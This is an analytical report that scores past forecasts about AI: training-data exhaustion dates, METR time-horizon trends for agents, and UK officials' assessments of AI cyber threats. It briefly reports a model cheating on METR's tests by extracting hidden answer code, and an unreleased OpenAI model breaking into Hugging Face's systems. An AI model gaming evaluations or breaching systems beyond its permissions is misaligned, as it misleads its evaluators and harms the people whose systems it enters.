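High-quality text did not run out before 2026, contrary to the best-known early projection. Developers were still enlarging their training sets in 2025, at about the expected rate. The projection was nearly right about demand but badly underestimated supply. Its 2024 revision gives a range of 2026 to 2032, which has only just begun. The few dataset sizes that developers have disclosed are consistent with the revision.

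### Finding where two lines cross

The researchers estimate how much human-written text exists, extrapolate the size of the largest training sets, and project when the two will be equal.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) summarized the first version of the projection. The median date for running out of high-quality text was mid-2024 if training sets kept growing as they had, and early 2024 if they grew in line with projected compute. Both 90% intervals ended before 2026. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050. The team called its assumptions "unrealistic" because they ruled out any major gain in data efficiency. Based on a poll of Epoch AI staff, it estimated a chance of about 20% that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

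The 2024 revision builds up the supply of text from the size of the public web:

usable tokens = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token × usable share × value of repetition

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each input, gives a median of 510 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and that training on it several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Taking 20% of the median and multiplying by four gives a usable supply of about 400 trillion tokens, which matches the paper's chart for 2028. The June 2024 summary gives the supply as 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000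 trillion.

For demand, they fitted a line to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown 2.4x a year. The largest held about 10 trillion tokens at the time. They also made a second estimate from compute. A model gets the most from a fixed amount of compute if developers train it on about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers). Since compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the optimal number of tokens is:

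tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text. Giving the two estimates equal weight produced a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. By then, training a compute-optimal model would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4.

### Why the date moved by four years

The 2022 version estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good training data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform the curated collections. Because there is far more web text, this raised the estimated stock fivefold. Other experiments showed that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which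 raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5.

Together, those corrections made the estimated stock roughly 30 times larger but moved the projected date by only about four years, because demand growing at 2.4x a year rises 30-fold in ln 30 / ln 2.4 = 3.9 years. A threefold error in the supply estimate would move the date by only 15 months, so the date is fairly robust to such errors.

Overtraining makes the projected date earlier. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run once it has users. Overtraining by a factor of five means using five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. For the same compute, this takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and would use up the stock by 2027. With overtraining by a factor of 100, the projected date was 2025.

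Developers did heavily overtrain models, but mostly ones that took far less compute than the largest. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model, which uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, on 36 trillion tokens, or about 1,600 per active parameter. That is 80 times the optimal ratio of about 20, although that ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Training the model took about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Meta used far more compute to train Llama 3.1-405B than Alibaba used for Qwen3, but trained it on about 39 tokens per parameter, or twice the optimal ratio.

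### What officials made of it

None of the three official editions repeated the 2022 projection that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in May 2024, a month before Epoch AI announced the revision of that projection. The report gave a later date, 2030, for a possible slowdown. That looks like good judgment in hindsight, though the report does not explain the choice.

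The interim edition's figures for demand are inconsistent. It describes training sets as growing 2.5x a year in one place and tenfold every three years, or about 2.15x a year, in another. Its example, from two billion tokens in 2017 to three trillion in 2023, works out at 3.4x a year. Starting from 15 trillion tokens, demand would reach 300 trillion in 3.9 years at the slowest of these rates and in 2.4 years at the fastest.

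The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also gave 2030 as the date by which demand could exhaust human-written internet text. The heading above that passage describes the supply of pre-training data as likely sufficient until then. The two statements are compatible, since text could run out around the end of the decade, or developers could stretch it with images, video and machine-written data. But an official who read only one of them could have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which it was.

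The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, mistakenly puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10^13 (10 trillion) tokens and describes training sets as "approaching this limit". Ten trillion was the 2022 estimate. The 2024 revision, which the report cites as its source, gives an estimate 30 times higher. Meta had also passed 10 trillion almost two years before the report, when it trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The error makes a shortage seem imminent, although the same report describes data growth as feasible until around 2030.

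### How large training sets have become

The training-set sizes below come from Epoch AI's published table. Each is listed next to the size that growth of 2.5x a year from Llama 3 would have given on the same date.

| Model | Released | Tokens (trillions) | Trend from Llama 3 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
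| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 39 |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 | 49 |

Qwen3 was within 10% of the trend, an error of less than a month. The test covers only one year and two unusually large models, but this is about as close as any projection in this field has come. Llama 4's total may make the trend look slightly more accurate than it was, because Meta trained the model on images as well as text.

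The figure for gpt-oss-120b is hard to interpret because Epoch AI doesn't state its basis and lists a smaller OpenAI model released the same day at 23 trillion tokens. Dividing Epoch's compute estimate by six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token gives roughly 150 trillion, so the figure may have been inferred from compute rather than counted from text. In that case, it could include repeated passes over the same text and the model's own output during post-training. If the figure describes ordinary training text, OpenAI had already used half the estimated stock by August 2025.

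The table ends in August 2025 and includes no Claude or Gemini models. If the trend has continued, the largest training set now holds about 170 trillion tokens. It is not publicly known whether any developer has one that large.

Qwen3 is therefore the best starting point for calculating when the lines will cross. At 2.5x a year, growth from 36 trillion to 300 trillion takes

ln(300/36) / ln 2.5 = 2.3 years

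from April 2025, which is August 2027. The next table varies both assumptions. The 2x rate is roughly the growth from Llama 3 to Llama 4, and 3.7x is Epoch AI's current estimate for all language models since 2010, a broader sample than the 80 models behind the 2.4x.

| Growth of training sets | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | October 2026 | May 2028 | February 2030 |
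| 2.5x a year | June 2026 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 3.7x a year | February 2026 | December 2026 | November 2027 |

Every date falls within the projected range of 2026 to 2032. The figure of about 100 trillion tokens in the left-hand column is also the amount of text available without repetition if a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web is usable. A developer who followed the trend of 2.5x growth a year would have used all the good public text once by about the middle of this year, and would now be training on repeated text.

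These calculations hold the stock of text fixed. This matters little because the stock grows slowly, by an estimated 0% to 10% a year according to Villalobos and colleagues.

### Substitutes for new text

The interim edition reports that training on the same data four times was worth roughly as much as having four times the data, with smaller benefits from further repetition. But the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so it can't be added again.

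Synthetic data, which AI models write, has worked best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can generate many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem and train on the correct ones. OpenAI's o1 improved largely by learning which of its own chains of reasoning led to success, according to the January 2025 edition, and Meta used synthetic data at several stages of training Llama 3. The evidence is mixed for subjects without such a check. When each generation of models is trained on the output of the last, the models lose the rarer features of human writing and get worse, though mixing in human text reduces the problem.

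A cheaper variant starts from the web text that standard filtering discards, which is much of what a crawler collects. *RePro* (2025) describes training language models to recycle web text for pre-training while staying faithful to the original. The paper calls the scarcity of good data a bottleneck already in 2025, although the estimated stock was still mostly unused. It may be using a stricter definition of "good". Stricter selection also helps, but only modestly. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did best after researchers discarded about half of a deduplicated web collection, but they judge that tripling the amount of text would have helped more.

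Images and video are plentiful, but researchers disagree on how far they can replace text. Counting an image or a second of video as 30 tokens, Villalobos and colleagues estimated stocks of 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and concluded that these could not prevent a bottleneck. Even if every such token were as useful as a token of text, adding them all to the 300 trillion tokens of text would delay the point when training datasets outgrow the stock by only about two years, if datasets grow 2.5x a year. The January 2025 edition was more optimistic, citing estimates that data of all types could support training runs 1,000 to ten million times the size of GPT-4's, a wide range that reflects how little is known about what models learn about language from video.

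Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success, may matter most because it adds data and also lets developers use more compute without needing more web pages. Since late 2024, the leading companies have moved a good deal of their effort toward it. As with synthetic data, the limitation is that someone or something has to judge whether the model succeeded.

Private data and paid writing look like worse sources. Private messages and posts on closed platforms could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but using them would be a grave breach of privacy and would delay a bottleneck by only a year and a half. Paying people to write is even slower. Ten million people typing full time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

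### Lawsuits and blocked crawlers

Public text can be unavailable to a developer because a court forbids its use or a website blocks the programs that collect it. Both early official editions mentioned legal limits, and the January 2025 edition warned that training on certain types of data might become illegal. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens does not account for these restrictions.

Demand grows so fast that even a large cut in the stock would move the date when demand reaches it by only a few years. If half the stock became off limits, that date would come about nine months earlier, assuming demand grows 2.5x a year. Losing 90% would bring it forward by two and a half years, from August 2027 to early 2025, and Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would already have exceeded the remaining stock.

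But the losses would be uneven. Publishers of books, journalism and research have the most reason to sue or block crawlers, and their text is probably worth more per token than the average web page. A developer that lost a small share of its tokens could therefore lose a much larger share of the data's value. Restrictions may also have little effect on developers that can pay for licenses or that collected a site's data before it restricted access.

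### Scoring three different claims

Discussions of "running out of data" tend to merge three claims that have fared differently: that developers will use the whole stock of data, that AI progress will slow as a result, and that developers will have to change their methods.

The 2022 projection's dates for when training sets would use the full stock of text were too early, probably by about three years. Its central dates were early to mid-2024, and the best current estimate is August 2027. The team correctly expected training sets to outgrow 10 trillion tokens in the first half of 2024, as Llama 3's did that April. But their estimate of the starting stock of usable text was far too low, and a better growth rate would not have fixed that error.

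The projections in the 2024 revision and the January 2025 edition are both on pace but unproven. The January 2025 edition's date of 2030 is easier to meet because it is a deadline rather than a central estimate.

Nobody has shown that a shortage of text has caused a slowdown. The interim edition said only that it "could" by 2030, which is difficult to check against outcomes. Capabilities have kept improving. The largest known training run has barely grown since early 2025, but scarce chips and the appeal of post-training are enough to explain that. A shortage of good text may also have made bigger pre-training runs less attractive, but outsiders cannot separate its effect from the other reasons.

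Using the full stock of text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep the text fixed and enlarge the model, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would be equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. With compute growing 4x a year, that is more than three years of extra growth. If text runs out in 2028 as projected, the shortage might still not cause a plateau before the 2030s.

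The 2024 paper's claim about methods has held up best. The paper argued that progress could continue into the 2030s only with new sources of data or techniques that need less data, and that developers would probably adopt alternatives before the text ran out. Developers had begun to do so by the end of 2024, well before the projected date. It is unclear how much of this was a response to scarcity, because training on problems with checkable answers would have been worth doing even with unlimited text.

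The projected range of 2026 to 2032 could still prove right without any further change in the trend. Training sets need to grow only eightfold from the size of Qwen3's to reach 300 trillion tokens. Even at 1.5x a year, well below any of the measured rates, they would reach that size in the summer of 2030. The developers with the most compute publish nothing about their data, so one of them may be much closer to 300 trillion tokens than Alibaba was with Qwen3.

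If the projection fails, the more likely reason is that demand for data levels off. In Epoch AI's table, every model released after April 2025 except gpt-oss-120b used less data than Qwen3. If developers now gain more from filtering, practice and synthetic problems than from additional web pages, the largest training sets could stay below 100 trillion tokens of human text indefinitely. Training sets would then never use up the stock of human text, and the projection would have overestimated their growth even though its estimate of the stock was sound.

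## Did AI agents improve at the projected rate?

AI agents improved faster than projected on the tests behind the projection. The length of software task they could finish was projected to double about every seven months, but since early 2025 it has doubled about every four. By April 2026, agents were about eight months ahead of the projection at the 80% success rate that officials used. At a 50% success rate, they may have been 16 months ahead by November. Agents look much weaker in real work. Data from two AI companies suggest that on the work of the companies' own staff, agents reach 80% success only on jobs that take a person about ten minutes.

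### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR began with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

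Next, the researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no successful attempts, they estimated the length themselves.

They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task, recorded every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

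success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β).

For example, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks and a reported 80% horizon of 38 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 83% of half-hour tasks and 34% of eight-hour ones.

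A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

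Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The fitted line implies that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this growth rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

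### From the trend to an official projection

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a 50% horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029. The 80% interval starts in mid-2028 and ends in either mid-2030 or mid-2031, because two passages of the paper give different dates.

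That interval covers measurement noise but not future changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, which the researchers considered the larger sources of uncertainty. They also noticed that o3 was well above the long-run trend line. If growth continued at its 2024–2025 rate, AI agents could reach the month-long horizon in 2027 or even late 2026, but the researchers had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

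The chart of these results soon became one of the best known in AI. Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The chart also became a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, as foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

The report's February 2026 edition put the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes and projected several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Those projections could mean very different horizons, depending on whether they refer to the start or end of each year. At the edition's seven-month doubling time, the horizon would be 1.5 hours at the start of 2027 and 4.9 hours at the end. It would be about 50 hours in January 2030, or six to seven working days, and 170 hours that December, or a working month. "Several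 hours" therefore fits the end of 2027 best, and "several days" fits only the start of 2030.

Newer figures already pointed to faster growth. On the revised task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, almost the same as before, but only 89 days since 2024. The official edition had used a reasonable average for the whole period, although agents were by then improving faster than that.

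In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing 2.8x a year. That is a little slower than METR's long-run trend. METR's suite also includes programming and machine learning tasks, so the faster growth on that suite is only indirect evidence that the institute underestimated growth in cybersecurity.

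### Scoring the trend

On METR's revised suite, reported 80% horizons rose from 38 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 186 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Over those eight months, a seven-month doubling would have given

38 × 2^(8/7) = 84 minutes

The projection was too low by a factor of 2.2, or 1.1 doublings. Agents made about 16 months of projected progress in eight months. The table compares this result with the results expected from METR's faster trends. Those trends describe 50% horizons, but the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate in the 2025 paper.

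| Doubling time | Period it describes | 80% horizon in April 2026 | Error against 186 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | 84 minutes | 8 months too slow |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 137 minutes | 2 months too slow |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 254 minutes | 1 month too fast |

A projection based on either of the recent trends would have been much more accurate than one based on the long-run trend. The rate that best fit these eight months was between the two recent rates.

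The GPT-5 figure fits METR's other data. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes on the original suite. METR's revision raised its 50% horizon by 55%, and the same increase would raise the 80% horizon to 39 minutes. Comparing the old 25 minutes with the new 186 minutes would make the trend look a year too slow, and the change of tasks would account for four months of that error.

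The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is less certain. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the model's 80% horizon of 186 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly 12 to 19 hours. The day METR added the model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A longer comparison is possible at the 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when the paper first came out, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised suite. The next table starts from that figure and projects a doubling every seven months.

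| Model | Date | Projected horizon | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Months too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 minutes | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 minutes | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 minutes | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 14 |
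| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 7.9 hours | About a work week | 16 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's newest results, published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model could finish tasks that take a human about a work week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The table counts a work week as 40 hours and dates the model by METR's update. OpenAI had released the model by September, so using its release date would make the error larger. The update added much longer tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

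The size of the error also depends on the projection's starting point. In January 2026, Cotra calculated from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A 40-hour horizon in November is only about twice that projection, or roughly seven months ahead of it. The older projection was further off because agents had already exceeded it in 2025.

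The speed-up was visible as early as August 2025, when Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had thought agents might reach eight hours by then, and he took the actual result as a sign that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

### When the projected dates would arrive

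A 50% horizon of 167 hours is about two doublings from 40 hours. If agents keep doubling their horizon every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours around July 2027, two years before the paper's central estimate. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months now, they would reach it in early 2028, before the 80% interval begins. The alternative projection, based on growth in 2024 and 2025, looks much more accurate, although its earliest date of late 2026 has almost passed.

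The official projection was that AI agents would complete tasks lasting several hours with 80% success by 2027. They did so in April 2026, two months after the projection was published, if three hours counts as "several". They could also reach several days at least two years before the official date of 2030. If "several days" means at least 24 working hours, agents starting from 186 minutes would reach that level around the end of 2027 at the old rate of improvement, or in early 2027 at the recent rate.

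### How far to trust the measurements

The intervals around individual models are very wide, but they mostly affect the size of the error. Even the low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the 3.1 hours that the trend projected. The low ends of the other measured intervals in the table are also above their projections, although o3's is only just above. These comparisons treat the starting value of 60 minutes as exact, although its interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Errors tend to affect all the models together, so if the starting value is wrong, the later values are probably wrong in a similar way.

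A bigger weakness is the shortage of long tasks. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. If researchers overestimate how long these tasks take people, recent models will look better than they are, while older models, which rarely completed such long tasks, will look about the same, so growth will appear too fast.

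Other biases could make growth appear slower than it was. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up on a hard task. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger testers had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical professional, and horizons would have grown faster than measured.

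Cheating has made some recent results almost unusable. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. According to 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese report on the evaluation, the result varied between 11.3 and 270 hours, with an interval from 5 to 11,400 hours.

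A result with such a wide interval is almost no help in judging how far ahead of the trend the model was. But the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 4.9 hours for June 2026, which is just below the interval's lower end. With a figure of 11.3 hours, the projection would still have been eight months too slow.

METR's change of tasks also affects the score, especially for 2025. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56, so the trend would be about four months too slow by August 2025, instead of seven. For Claude Opus 4.5, three months later, both suites give an error of about eight months. METR attributes the difference partly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which it chose without a rigid rule. In March 2026, after publishing the revised figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5, METR corrected a separate mistake in its curve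 fitting.

Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task gets steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time it takes humans rises. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

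This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive. On the revised suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so much of the rise to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes was over the easy stretch, unlike the growth since then. If anything, Fithian's result would have led a forecaster in early 2025 to expect doubling to slow down, but it sped up.

METR has defended its use of an exponential curve by comparing it with the alternatives. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and without one, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to prefer an exponential for that period, but they do not show that its doubling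 time will stay constant, and the doubling time has changed since 2024.

### Choosing between 50% and 80%

A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work. If an agent fails half the time, someone has to check everything it does, and checking may take nearly as long as doing the job. The 80% rate used in the official edition is closer to what an employer would want, though still far from the reliability of software such as payroll systems.

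The choice of success rate greatly affects the length of the time horizon but matters less for the trend. On the original task suite, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. A policymaker who mistook the 50% figure for the 80% figure would have thought agents were more than two doublings ahead of where they were, or about 17 months at the seven-month doubling rate. The two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

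For the strongest models, the 80% horizon depends less on extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview's is about three hours, and METR has many more tasks and human completion times at that length than at 16 hours. Errors on the long tasks can still affect the estimate, because it comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks.

Critics have asked why METR doesn't report 99% horizons. METR answers that this would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could skew the results. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99%. METR expects higher success rates to show a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so close. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, and a similar trend would not show how long the 99% horizon is.

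### Tidy tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times know no more about the project than the agent does. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and someone familiar with the project might finish much sooner. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

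Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of tasks agents can complete differs greatly between fields. These results are METR's best evidence that the trend is not an artifact of tidy tests. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

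The November 2026 update also tested agents on work that requires judgment. In one test, agents designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, agents did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

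In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its general capability index.

The largest reported gap is with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with an estimate of the 80% horizon that METR's method would give the best models. The estimate for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

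The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from Epoch's capability index, not a METR measurement, and it looks too high. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon would be roughly 7 to 10 hours, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's own comparison for matching models gives a similar ratio of 33.

Some of this gap may reflect differences in measurement. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for any agent, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or a piece of information. If that were true of 15% of tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. On the curve for GPT-5 above, this would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of 5.7. If the companies also measure task length by how long their own experienced staff would take, METR's comparison of contractors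 and maintainers suggests that the horizon would shrink by a further factor of 5 to 18. Together these effects could explain most or all of a 33-fold gap, but they would not explain why OpenAI's figure grew so slowly.

The internal figures may be more relevant to a government that wants to know when agents will take over work in its own offices. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 12 minutes in September 2026, it would reach three hours around the end of 2028, later than the official edition's projection of by 2027.

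## How did forecasts based on judgement compare with extrapolated trends?

Forecasts based on judgement have seldom been more accurate than a simple trend line for the same quantity. Those about AI mostly underestimated progress, often predicting less than the trend implied. British officials' forecasts about AI and security have held up so far, but most of them were easy to get right.

### Probability words in British assessments

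In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* set out what officials expected from generative AI over roughly the next 18 months. It was an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that did not represent government policy. The officials drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the launch announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

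The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, followed in January 2024 with *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. In May 2025 it published a successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

All three documents use a standard yardstick that gives each probability term a range. "Highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%, "unlikely" 25% to 35%, "highly likely" 80% to 90% and "almost certain" 95% to 100%. This makes the forecasts easier to score than one such as "roughly 100x" with no stated probability. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. At the midpoint of its range, 30%, a forecast of "unlikely" scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event doesn't happen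 and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does.

The table scores six statements, using the middle of each range.

| Published | Event | Probability word | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | Apparently not | 0.09 |
| October 2023 | The pace of AI development slows by 2025 | Unlikely | No, judged by capabilities | 0.09 |
| October 2023 | Open models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely | No | 0.02 |
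| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | Almost certain | Yes, according to the NCSC | 0.00 |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Apparently not | 0.09 |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Open | None yet |

The five settled forecasts average 0.06, which is good, but five are too few to judge calibration. Three of the events were rated "unlikely", and none happened. If the three were independent and each had a 30% chance, there would be about a one-in-three chance of none happening (0.7³ = 34%).

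The officials' forecast about hacking had a much wider margin if "by 2025" meant the start of the year rather than the end. The best AI score on Cybench, a test drawn from professional hacking competitions, rose from 35% of tasks at the end of 2024 to 82% a year later. The forecast was also safer because "fully automate computer hacking" is a very demanding standard. In May 2025 the NCSC still thought that skilled attackers would have to stay involved in advanced attacks.

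The forecast about open models was more specific. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open ones, were still about four months behind the leading American models, and possibly more.

The NCSC's prediction of more and worse attacks is harder to check, because it gave no number for either volume or impact. In its annual review for 2024, the NCSC (2024) reported that criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, a notice about a speech by the agency's chief, makes the same claim and cites the January assessment. This is some confirmation, but it comes from the agency that made the forecast and uses almost the same words.

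Some official statements can't be scored. In October 2023, the officials wrote that criminals were "less likely" to create novel malware with AI, but gave no probability. They also wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and called it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, a claim that would be very hard to prove wrong.

### The forecast that is still open

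In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people, for instance through convincing phishing emails. It thought that finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them would still depend on human experts in the near term. Its forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. Sixteen months later, it judged that AI help with this technical work would "highly likely" be the most significant development. The two assessments cover different periods, so the second doesn't prove the first wrong, but it suggests that AI's usefulness for technical work grew faster than the NCSC had expected.

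The NCSC's remaining forecast was that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027". That period ends in less than four weeks if "to 2027" means the start of the year, or in a little over a year if it means the end. The forecast looks weaker than it did in May 2025, because an unreleased OpenAI model has since broken into Hugging Face's systems. That incident may not count against it, since the NCSC was writing about deliberate attackers and did not define "advanced".

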